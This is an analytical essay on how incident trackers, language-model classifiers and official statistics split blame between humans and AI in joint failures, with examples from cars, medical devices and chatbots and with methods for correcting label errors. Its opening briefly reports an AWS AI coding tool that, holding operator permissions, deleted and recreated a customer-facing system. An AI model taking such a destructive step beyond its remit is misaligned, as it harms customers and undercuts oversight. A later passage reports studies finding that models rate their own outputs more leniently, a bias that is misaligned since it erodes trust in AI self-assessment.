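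Amazon's argument about prevention is stronger. Tighter permissions would also stop a careless engineer, and the company afterwards required peer review for access to live systems. But these safeguards also point to a cause that neither "user" nor "AI" describes well. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS had given its AI tools an operator's permissions without requiring such a review. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that its leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use. An AcciMap would place these decisions at a higher level than both the engineer and the agent.

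As with San Antonio, the Entity label would depend on which account the coder read. A coder with only Amazon's post would choose Human, and one with only the OECD entry would choose AI.

### How the type of report affects the answer

Labels from police forms tend to lean toward the human. In the Michigan crash study, for example, the officers' labels all described what drivers did. An officer using those labels could record that the Ford's driver did not stop, but not that the car did not brake.

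A company's statement is likely to favour the explanation that is better for its product. Amazon sells Kiro, so "user error" does less damage to its business than "AI error" would. But companies do not always blame the user alone. After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, the company clearly described a joint failure when it stated that "Neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the tractor-trailer".

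AI incident databases lean toward AI because they include an event only if an AI system played some part. The OECD's model has to explain how a system led to harm, so its explanations focus on the system. The 71% of incidents labelled AI under the MIT scheme is not necessarily too high, because a collection of AI incidents should contain many in which AI really was the main cause.

News articles could favour either side. Awad and colleagues describe early coverage of the 2016 Tesla crash as heavily skewed towards blaming the driver. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence of this. A classifier given only the first week's articles might have used the rumour when assigning blame.

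### Do language models have a lean of their own?

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested whether gender affects how language models assign blame between people. They took 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, changed only the genders, and had four models judge each version. Most verdicts stayed the same, but the ones that changed consistently favoured women. The odds that a model blamed the writer fell by 9–52% when the writer was a woman, and were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman.

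So the victim's identity can affect the verdict even more than the defendant's. For the San Antonio crash, it would be worth checking whether a model's label changes if the Honda's driver is sober, or a parent with children in the back, since neither detail changes what the Ford or its driver did.

Models also differ in the kinds of causes they tend to choose. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) had three models explain people's successes and failures by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, or luck. The answers varied with the person's gender, nationality, race and religion. Apart from those differences, the smallest model, Aya Expanse 8B, tended to choose difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose effort and ability. If the models explain accidents in the same way, switching from Aya to one of the others could shift a database's labels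 from circumstances to people, even if the incidents stayed the same.

The wording of the question also matters. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how models and people judge patients whose illness is linked to habits such as smoking or drinking. On average, the models held patients less responsible for the disease than people did, mostly because of models that do not reason before answering. The gap widened when the question used the word "fault" instead of "responsibility", a change that did not affect people's answers. The MIT definition of Entity refers to the main cause, while Mylius's description of the label uses the word "responsible", and a model might interpret the two differently.

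Yu and colleagues ran a broader test, with 32 models and 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models only partly agreed with human judgments, and larger models agreed more. The researchers kept only questions that two psychology experts had answered the same way, which is sensible for a benchmark but removes the cases most like a joint failure, where experts might well disagree. The scenarios are also about people, not machines.

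Other studies test whether models favour AI, though not whether they excuse its failures. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models predicted about 10% higher salaries for a job when only its title was changed to an AI-related one. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models seemed averse to algorithms in some tests but not in others. When models saw the track records of an algorithm and a person and had to choose between them, they generally picked the algorithm even though the person had performed better.

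Some evidence suggests that models are lenient towards themselves. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the researchers credited to other models. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a general preference for text by models and no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents made risky decisions together, and the gap between the credit they took for successes and the blame they accepted for failures was smaller than it was for people. Any such leniency could matter for the MIT tracker, which has used Claude models and may have had to label incidents that involved Claude.

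It is hard to predict from this evidence which way a classifier would lean, because a model that rates AI highly might blame the car less, or might apply a higher standard to the car and blame it more. None of these studies tested whether a model would name the person or the AI system as the main cause of a joint failure, so the direction of any lean in the existing cause labels is unknown.

### A test with paired reports

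Researchers could measure how far the labels lean toward the human or the machine by adapting the method that Sharma and colleagues used for gender. They would write two versions of each report that differ only in one detail that should not affect the label, then have the classifier label each version separately.

| What changes | Version A | Version B | Labels without a lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The driver did not brake for the stationary car. The driving system did not brake either. | The driving system did not brake for the stationary car. The driver did not brake either. | The same |
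| Wording | A driver using BlueCruise hit a stationary car. | A Ford under the control of BlueCruise hit a stationary car. | The same |
| Identity | A pharmacist checked a prescription and missed a tenfold overdose. The AI system that made the second check missed it too. | An AI system checked a prescription and missed a tenfold overdose. The pharmacist who made the second check missed it too. | Opposite |

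The identity pair uses a pharmacy because the roles in San Antonio are too different to swap. In the pharmacy, both parties do the same job and make the same mistake. The human checks first in version A, and the AI checks first in version B. A classifier that always treats the first checker as the main cause will therefore choose Human for A and AI for B, and one that always treats the second checker as the main cause will do the reverse. A classifier that chooses Human both times has been influenced by whether the checker is human or AI, not by the checker's role.

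Suppose the researchers test 200 such pairs, and the classifier gives opposite labels to 150 of them, chooses Human twice for 40 and chooses AI twice for 10. If its errors were random, it would choose Human twice about as often as AI twice, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 400 labels, 230 are Human, or 57.5%, whereas a classifier with no lean would average 50%.

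Choosing Human twice might be correct, because a pharmacist has a professional duty to catch an overdose and software does not, even when they do the same job. The researchers could make the two parties more equal by stating in both versions that the hospital relied on the second checker to stop errors, but some of the measured lean might still reflect a reasonable view about duty. The order pairs avoid this problem because changing the order of the sentences doesn't change anyone's duty.

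People should label the pairs too, with each person seeing only one version, so that researchers can tell whether a model has copied a human lean or has a different one. Some reports should be of realistic length, since a single word probably has more influence in a two-sentence story than in a long article. Each model should also label every report several times, because a model as inconsistent as Haiku 4.5 was in the MIT pilot would often label the two versions in a pair differently, whatever the researchers had changed. With 200 pairs of each kind and three runs, the test would take 3,600 labels per model, a little over twice the number needed to label the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents once.

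## How do labelling choices change the totals?

Even if a classifier were unbiased and read every report correctly, its totals would depend on rules somebody chose beforehand, such as how many causes to record and which events to include. The totals also might not show whether the automation made driving safer, which is what a road safety regulator most needs to know. An example with invented numbers shows why.

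In a hypothetical set of 1,000 road hazards, such as cars stopped in a lane, an attentive driver always avoids the hazard, and an inattentive driver always hits it unless the car brakes. Without automation, drivers are inattentive at 5% of the hazards, so there are 50 crashes. With partial automation, they are inattentive at 20%, and the system misses 30% of the hazards. If the two failures are independent, both occur at 6% of the hazards (0.20 × 0.30), so there are 60 crashes.

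All 60 crashes are joint failures, because either the driver or the system could have prevented each one. A coder who always picks the driver will report that 100% were Human, and one who always picks the system will report that 100% were AI. Readers cannot tell from either figure that automation added 10 crashes.

The 10 extra crashes are the net result of two larger effects. If drivers had stayed as attentive as before, the system's braking would have prevented 35 of the original 50 crashes, leaving 15 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30). The extra inattention added 45.

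| | Inattentive drivers | Hazards the system misses | Crashes | Change from no automation | Share labelled Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 5% | | 50 | | 100% |
| Automation | 20% | 30% | 60 | +10 | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Automation, drivers as attentive as before | 5% | 30% | 15 | −35 | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Automation, better system | 20% | 20% | 40 | −10 | Anything from 0 to 100% |

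In the last row, the system misses 20% of the hazards instead of 30%, and automation now prevents 10 crashes instead of adding 10. The coders' reports stay at 100% Human or 100% AI. A share of causes therefore doesn't measure risk, because the same share can describe a system that makes the road safer or one that makes it more dangerous.

Some evidence supports the assumption that drivers pay less attention with automation. When the NTSB met to discuss the BlueCruise crashes, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that drivers using automated systems are much more likely than others to look at their phones or the car's screen. According to Spotlight PA (2026), she called the systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Her comparison of drivers does not establish the size of the change, so a fourfold increase is only an illustration.

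The assumption of independence matters just as much. With the same 20% and 30%, there would be no crashes if the system missed only hazards that drivers were watching, and 200 if it missed every hazard that drivers were not watching. Predicting the number of crashes therefore requires knowing how often the two failures occur together, not just how often each occurs.

### One label or several

If coders may record both causes, the 60 crashes produce 60 Human labels and 60 AI labels. This is a better record, but its percentages depend on whether the analyst divides by crashes or by labels. Each cause appears in 100% of the crashes and makes up 50% of the labels. A reader who sees "AI: 50%" could easily conclude that AI played no part in half the crashes.

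Analysts also have to decide what counts as one event. The OECD monitor lists the two BlueCruise crashes as a single entry, while the NTSB treats them as two crashes. They killed three people, so they could add one, two or three to a total, depending on whether analysts count entries, crashes or deaths.

Some road safety researchers record more than one factor for each crash. FMCSA's *Large Truck Crash Causation Study Summary Tables* describes a US government study of serious truck crashes that looked for both critical events and associated factors, so that agencies could choose effective countermeasures. A list of factors helps with this because the easiest thing to fix may not be the main cause. In the invented example, a regulator could reduce crashes by improving either the drivers' attention or the system's detection, regardless of which label the coders chose.

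### The first cause or the last

If each failure can have only one label, the labelling rule must specify which cause to keep. The Who&When benchmark for AI agents keeps the earliest decisive error, while a widely quoted statistic about road crashes comes from a rule that often keeps the last failure before the crash.

From 2005 to 2007, investigators for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined 5,470 crashes, a sample that represents about 2.2 million nationwide. According to *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), they assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, and is "often the last failure in the causal chain". Investigators normally assigned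 one per crash.

According to NHTSA's fact sheet, the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. The 94% comes from one of the data elements the survey recorded for each crash, and NHTSA's manual for the data mentions at least 600.

The inspection method also kept the vehicles' share low. Investigators did not examine the vehicles in detail and relied mostly on what they could see from outside, such as tyres and brakes. NHTSA cautions that the figures may not represent the role of internal problems. This kind of inspection would probably have missed a software fault.

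Even under a last-failure rule, the San Antonio crash is not clearly the driver's fault. Automatic emergency braking is meant to act when the driver has not reacted, so its failure to activate arguably came after his failure to brake. A first-cause rule would trace the crash to Ford's design of the cruise control. The coder could switch the label between Human and AI just by changing the rule, without learning anything new about the crash.

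The 94% figure became an argument for automation. NHTSA's website stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" in a section on the safety potential of automated vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. The NTSB's Homendy called this dangerous and said it relieved everybody else, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility for improving safety. Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reports that NHTSA quietly removed the figure from its materials within days of her criticism.

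In the invented example, the driver is the critical reason in all 50 crashes without automation, an even higher share than 94%, yet adding automation increases the total to 60. The argument is flawed because a high share for drivers shows that there are many human lapses for a machine to catch, but not how many it would catch or how many new lapses it would encourage.

### User error or device fault

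Figures on medical devices seem to show the opposite. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events involving 36 AI-enabled devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and 1 death.

Malfunctions therefore make up 94% of the events, the same percentage as for drivers in the crash survey. But "malfunction" is one of three event types here, alongside injury and death, and does not establish what went wrong. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that people cause car crashes and machines cause medical errors.

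*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 275 reports about one blood glucose monitor. Of these, 231 were filed under "Malfunction", but many of the written accounts gave user error as the cause. In one case, the user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips and got a false result. A classifier that used only the event type would attribute this failure to the device, while one that used the written account would attribute it to the user. If the monitor could reasonably have warned that the strips had expired, the failure was joint.

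A single much-reported product can also dominate a count of reports. Counting devices instead avoids this. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted device problems into 27 categories and noted whether each device had any report in each category, so a device with 231 reports of the same problem counts the same as a device with one. Counting reports exaggerates problems with popular or carefully monitored products, while counting devices hides how often a problem recurs.

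Excluding reports with no specified cause can change which category ranks first. In *Prevalence and root causes of operating room fires in the United States*, a study of FDA reports from 2014 to 2024, operator error was the most common root cause only after the researcher excluded those reports. Suppose that, of 100 fires, 60 have no specified cause, 25 are due to operators and 15 to equipment. Operators then account for 25% of all the fires but 62.5% of those with a known cause. The higher figure applies to all the fires only if the unexplained ones have the same mix of causes as the explained ones. The mix may differ because an operator's mistake can be easier to see than a fault inside a machine, or easier to hide.

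The totals also depend on how harm is defined. *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Only 16% involved actual harm, another 9% involved consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% were near misses. An analyst who counted only harm would have about 43 events to label instead of 266, and their causes might be quite different from those of the rest.

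None of these figures is a rate. *From model failure to system harm* warns that such reports can't reliably estimate how often AI devices are involved in adverse events. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, which covers a device used in heart procedures, explains that MAUDE does not record how many procedures took place, so a device's share of reports does not show its risk per procedure. A glucose monitor with 275 reports could be safer than one with 10 if far more people use it.

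### What gets into the database

The share of incidents labelled Human in the MIT tracker rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The other trends suggest a simpler explanation than people becoming more careless with AI or AI systems becoming more reliable.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose each year, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or manipulation.

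Human is the right label for fraud of this kind, but adding such cases raises the overall Human share even if joint failures haven't changed. Suppose a database has 100 accidents in one year, 30 labelled Human and 70 labelled AI. The next year it has the same number and mix of accidents, plus 100 deepfake scams, all labelled Human. The Human share rises from 30% to 65%, although drivers, doctors and the systems they rely on are failing exactly as before.

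The tracker's chart has filters for intent, domain and other labels, so anyone can test how much of its trend comes from fraud. If the Human share stays flat among unintentional incidents, the growth in deliberate misuse probably explains most of the rise. If the share rises among those incidents too, something else has changed, possibly the reporting or the classifier.

A category's share of incidents can also fall while its number of incidents grows. Reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for *Time* (Booth, 2026). If that means 50% in each of the two years, the 2024 total was 2.25 times the 2022 total. A category whose share halved over that period would still have about an eighth more incidents in 2024 than in 2022. The falling share of capability failures is therefore no evidence that AI systems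 fail less often.

Editors also influence the mix of incidents. Atherton counted 108 additions from November 2025 through January 2026 and described impersonation for profit as the largest theme. One of the 108 dated from 2020, so a year's total can still change years later. In the next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) reported searching intensively through news and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe for incidents it had missed. Such searches improve coverage, but a rise in incidents from a region may then only reflect more effort to find them.

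Relabelling may have changed the tracker's totals without any change in the events. In the earlier version, 35% of incidents were rated high risk under the EU AI Act, compared with 26% on the current page of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Judging by its other figures, the earlier version covered about 1,200 incidents, so roughly 425 were high risk, compared with about 415 of the 1,600 in the tracker now. Adding incidents can't reduce the number rated high risk. Rounding could account for a drop this small, but only if hardly any of the new incidents were high risk. More likely, the classifier now rates some of the old incidents differently, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative had tested a clearer prompt for this rating and planned to reprocess the database.

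### Reporting, exposure and harm per use

The medical reports, the deepfakes and the invented crashes all have the same difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines at least three things: how likely people are to report a harm, how much people use the system (which they call exposure), and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. A simple way to write this is

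recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

In the invented example, exposure is 1,000 hazards and harm per use is 6%, so there are 60 crashes. If twice as many people buy the same car and meet 2,000 hazards, there will be 120 crashes, even though each drive is no more dangerous. The recorded number will also double if only half the crashes reach the database at first and all of them do later. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. This is one reason we can't conclude that Tesla's cars are less safe than Ford's just because Tesla has many more reported incidents.

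Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For partial automation, one could ask how many of the hazards that cars meet with the system switched on lead to a crash in each calendar year. Answering this question does not require anyone to choose between the labels Human and AI. Asking it both for drives with the system and for similar drives without it would produce the 6% and the 5% in the invented example, which is the comparison that the labels leave out.

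The analyst next estimates exposure and harm per use for two periods and compares the trends. The problem is "escalating" if both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. When the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the analyst is supposed to call the question unclassifiable.

The main case concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from an AI chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The change from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on what one counts.

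| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times as many |
| Individual cases among those entries, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Harms estimated within those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
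| Harmful replies as a share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The large increase in the fourth row comes almost entirely from two entries that describe a general problem instead of a single event. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That entry adds one to a count of incidents but many thousands to a count of harms.

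The last two rows come from different evidence. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to the estimated number of people in the US using any AI chatbot, and concluded that such conversations had tripled from 4 million to 12 million. Using OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that the share of harmful replies fell from 60% until July 2025 to 8% by the last three months of that year.

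The case is classified as mitigating because use grew faster than harm, but the estimated number of harmful replies still rose by 1.6 million. The classification is also uncertain when errors in the estimates are taken into account, with a 59% probability for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

Those probabilities may not fully reflect the weakest assumption, which is that other companies' chatbots behaved and improved like ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate covers products that OpenAI did not test. If those products did not improve, harm per use fell by less than the estimate suggests.

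A comparison over time can be accurate even when the raw counts are not, because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always misses nine harms out of ten, its totals are far too low but its trend is still right. The trend can be misleading when the bias changes, for example when journalists become more interested in AI.

Deliberate attacks are the hardest case. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams and cyberattacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. As a result, nobody can yet say whether the harm per attempt is rising or falling. Scams are also a large part of recent additions to the MIT tracker, and they probably raise its Human share more than any other kind of incident.

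### Do the caveats travel with the numbers?

The tracker's pages warn that reporting is voluntary, the sample is biased and readers should treat trends as indicative. The MIT AI Risk Initiative names *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report as publications that have used its results, and the two treated these warnings very differently.

Booth's article in *Time* repeats most of these caveats. It explains that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, that journalists cover only some incidents, and that researchers had not yet fully validated the language model's classifications. It describes the most dramatic figure, an eightfold increase since 2022 in malicious uses of AI, as an increase in reports. The headline is less precise because it presents the numbers as evidence about AI's harms.

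A chart in the *World Disasters Report 2026*, published by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), shows the number of incidents in each of the tracker's seven risk domains from 2016 to 2025. The caption describes it as showing how "the severity of AI incidents" has changed. But the chart does not use the tracker's severity ratings, so a thousand minor incidents would raise its lines more than ten deadly ones. None of the tracker's warnings appears beside the chart.

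Neither publication used the Entity label, so they are evidence of how readers handle the tracker's figures in general. The history of the 94% statistic suggests what could happen to a figure about causes. Four years after NHTSA removed the statistic from its materials, the Senate Commerce Committee's notice for a hearing on self-driving cars, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), stated that "Approximately 94 percent of all traffic crashes are attributed to human error", then turned to fully autonomous vehicles. The survey behind the statistic covered only crashes from about two decades earlier in which at least one light passenger vehicle was damaged badly enough to need towing.

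A resident of Weston, Maine, also cited the figure in written testimony to the state legislature on a bill about vehicle inspections. The resident wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and argued that no data show inspections make roads safer. But if inspections work, they would help keep the share of mechanical failures low. The legislature's file also contains NHTSA's fact sheet, including its warnings that a critical reason is not a cause and that investigators had mostly looked at the vehicles from outside.

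## How can the totals be corrected?

A classifier's mistakes also distort the totals. Researchers can estimate how often it mislabels the incidents it receives and adjust the totals accordingly, though they can't label crashes that nobody reported. The adjustment makes each cause's share of incidents more accurate, but it doesn't measure risk. The standard methods assume that every incident has one correct label. That may not hold for joint failures, but we accept it at first because it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

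### How errors change a share

Suppose the only question is whether an incident's label should be Human. Sensitivity is the share of true Human incidents that the classifier finds, and specificity is the share of other incidents that it correctly leaves out. The share of incidents it labels Human is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The classifier's Human total is the number of Human incidents it finds plus the number of other incidents it labels Human by mistake.

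Suppose the true share of incidents with human causes is 30% in each of two years. In the first year, the database uses a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. The model correctly labels 24% of all incidents Human (0.80 × 0.30) and wrongly labels another 10.5% Human (0.15 × 0.70), for a total of 34.5%. In the second year, a better model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 produces 27% plus 3.5%, or 30.5%. A chart would show human causes falling by four percentage points, even though the true share stayed the same.

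Relabelling every incident with one model, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to do, would remove this false decline. The new totals would still not be comparable with totals already published from the old labels.

A total can also be right by luck. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a total is too high or too low depends on the true share. The first model overstates true shares below about 43% and understates those above it. At 43%, its total would be exactly right, although the model would still mislabel 17% of the incidents.

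### Working backwards

If we know the two error rates, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true share. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology, where diagnostic tests make the same two kinds of mistake:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected figure is (0.345 − 0.15) / 0.65 for the first model and (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 for its replacement. Both equal 0.30, so the correction removes the false fall from 0.345 to 0.305.

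In practice, people estimate the error rates by labeling a sample of incidents and comparing their labels with the classifier's. If they check 10 incidents and label 3 as Human, the estimate of sensitivity depends on those 3 alone. Suppose the first model correctly leaves out six of the other seven. The corrected share is then 39% if the model finds two of the three Human incidents and 24% if it finds all three, so a single incident changes the result by 15 percentage points.

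Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval that allows for the small number of checked incidents. The table applies it to the first model's 34.5%, assuming a database of 1,600 incidents.

| Incidents checked | What the model got right | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 3 Human, 6 of 7 others | 39% | 0–96% |
| 50 | 12 of 15 Human, 30 of 35 others | 31% | 13–48% |
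| 500 | 120 of 150 Human, 298 of 350 others | 30% | 24–36% |

Checking 10 incidents barely narrows the range for the corrected share. Even 500 would be too few to confirm or rule out a change of four points.

The correction is also unstable when the classifier is poor, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This divisor is 0.65 for the first model and 0 for a coin toss. It would be about 0.02 for the small model trained on Michigan police reports, which found only about 2% of the crashes in which both drivers were at fault. Dividing by 0.02 would magnify any error in the observed share roughly fiftyfold.

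If the classifier reports no cases, there is nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this happening with a classifier that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such an insensitive check is uninformative. Lambros and Wilson make a similar point about their security classifier, which never used the "out of scope" label. The Entity label has no value for joint failures, so its total for them is zero by design, and no correction can estimate from it how many there were.

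### When the error rates are not constant

With the Rogan–Gladen estimator, researchers can measure the classifier's error rates once and reuse them after the true share changes, provided the chance of a mistake depends only on the correct label. But this condition could easily fail for AI incidents, because some human causes are much easier to recognise than others.

Suppose the true share of Human incidents is 30% in both years, but in the second year more of them are deepfake scams and fewer are drivers' lapses. Scams are easy to classify, so the first model's sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 0.90, while its specificity stays at 0.85. Its raw total rises from 31.5% to 37.5%. An analyst who assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 in both years will correct these figures to 25.4% and 34.6%, which increases the false rise from 6 points to 9.

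Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. The study compared two language models' accuracy on biology questions, using a third model to mark the answers. For one of the two markers tried, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on one model's answers and 1.38 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models could make the more accurate one confidently appear to be the worse one.

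*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected GPT-5.4's labels for 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers after checking 164 pairs, and lists constant error rates as an assumption. For incident statistics, checking a separate sample for each year and each main type of incident would be safer, though it multiplies the work.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

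Prediction-powered inference measures how far the classifier's total is off in the checked sample and subtracts that error from the total for the rest, without estimating the two error rates. In the sample of 50 above, people labelled 15 incidents Human (30%). The first model labelled 17 of the 50 Human (34%), 12 correctly and 5 by mistake. It overcounted by 4 points, so its 34.5% share for the rest is corrected to 30.5%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative.

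*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Its formulas give the following 95% margins of error if people check 50 of 1,600 incidents and the true share is 30%.

| Method | First model (0.80, 0.85) | Replacement (0.90, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 human labels alone | ±13 points | ±13 points |
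| Rogan–Gladen | ±16 points | ±8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±11 points | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±10 points | ±7 points |

With the first model, an analyst who used the Rogan–Gladen estimator would do worse than one who ignored the other 1,550 machine labels. Even PPI++ narrows the margin only from 13 points to 10. Using the better model matters much more than choosing between these methods.

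It isn't safe to reuse a correction from prediction-powered inference in another year, because the model's error changes with the true share. The first model overcounts by 4.5 points when the true share is 30% but undercounts by 6 points when it is 60%, so each new collection needs its own sample.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which could test whether the Human share differs between cars and chatbots. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Model Hacking* that the method replaces the machine labels with corrected values. In the simplest form, each incident has the same chance of a human check, say 1 in 32. An unchecked incident keeps its machine label, which is 1 for Human and 0 for anything else. When a check reveals an error, the correction is multiplied by 32, because that incident represents 32 similar ones. A missed Human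 incident therefore gets 0 + 32 = 32, and one wrongly labelled Human gets 1 − 32 = −31. The individual values look absurd, but they give the right answer on average.

The method works even if the classifier is badly biased. It mainly requires that people choose at random which incidents to check, and that each incident has a known chance above zero of being chosen. The chances may differ, so editors could check a random half of a database's crashes involving partial automation and a random tenth of everything else. But they could not use a sample of labels they happened to notice, because nobody knows how likely they were to notice each one. The 10 incidents in the MIT pilot have a similar weakness, since the Initiative chose them to cover all seven risk domains. Drawing incidents at random within each domain, and recording the chances, would solve this.

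Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts of 20 security risks in a real collection of incidents for classifier errors, then ranked the risks by the corrected counts. The rankings were very uncertain. For most risks, the 90% interval covered ten or more of the 20 places. Prompt injection ranked 12th, with an interval from 4th to 18th. Nobody had checked the precision of the labels on the 342 incidents described in news summaries, so Lambros and Wilson started their statistical model from the assumption that every precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

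### How often does the model change the conclusion?

Baumann and colleagues tested how often these errors change a study's conclusions. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, using several prompts. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% with the smallest. The models were from the GPT-4o era, so current ones may well do better.

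Researchers can also influence the result through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt, without changing its meaning, shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Swapping in synonyms made no clear difference. Rewriting a tracker's prompt could therefore create a trend as easily as changing its model.

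A more accurate classifier can give a worse estimate if its errors differ between the groups being compared. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which the true effect was 1.0. A classifier that was 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate. The one that missed more side effects in patients taking the drug gave 0.37, and the one that missed more in the other patients gave 1.43. An incident classifier that recognises human causes better in scams than in car crashes would likewise distort a comparison between the two.

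Yang and Wang also repeated a study of credit and blame, a subject fairly close to cause labels. The original researchers had found that Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news and blames outside forces for bad news. Some language models reproduced that result. Others reversed it, making officials seem more likely to be blamed for bad news.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) also found that the choice of model could reverse a result. Correcting the labels with a human-checked sample restored valid estimates but made them less precise, and combining several open-weight models recovered much of the lost precision. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, corrections sharply reduced false findings but increased, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real effects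 that researchers missed. Many incident trends would probably be inconclusive after an honest correction.

### If there is no single correct label

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for resolving disagreements. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, but doing the same with AI incidents would remove many of the joint failures.

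Suppose that of 1,000 incidents, 250 are clearly Human, 650 are clearly AI and 100 are joint failures. One panel of reviewers labels every joint failure Human, and another labels every one AI. A perfect correction will give a Human share of 35% with the first panel's labels and 25% with the second's. Checking more incidents would not remove this difference, because the panels follow different rules.

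In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models matched a given person on about 89% of the texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when those two disagreed. Many of the disagreements between models and people therefore seem to come from the texts or the instructions rather than from mistakes peculiar to the models.

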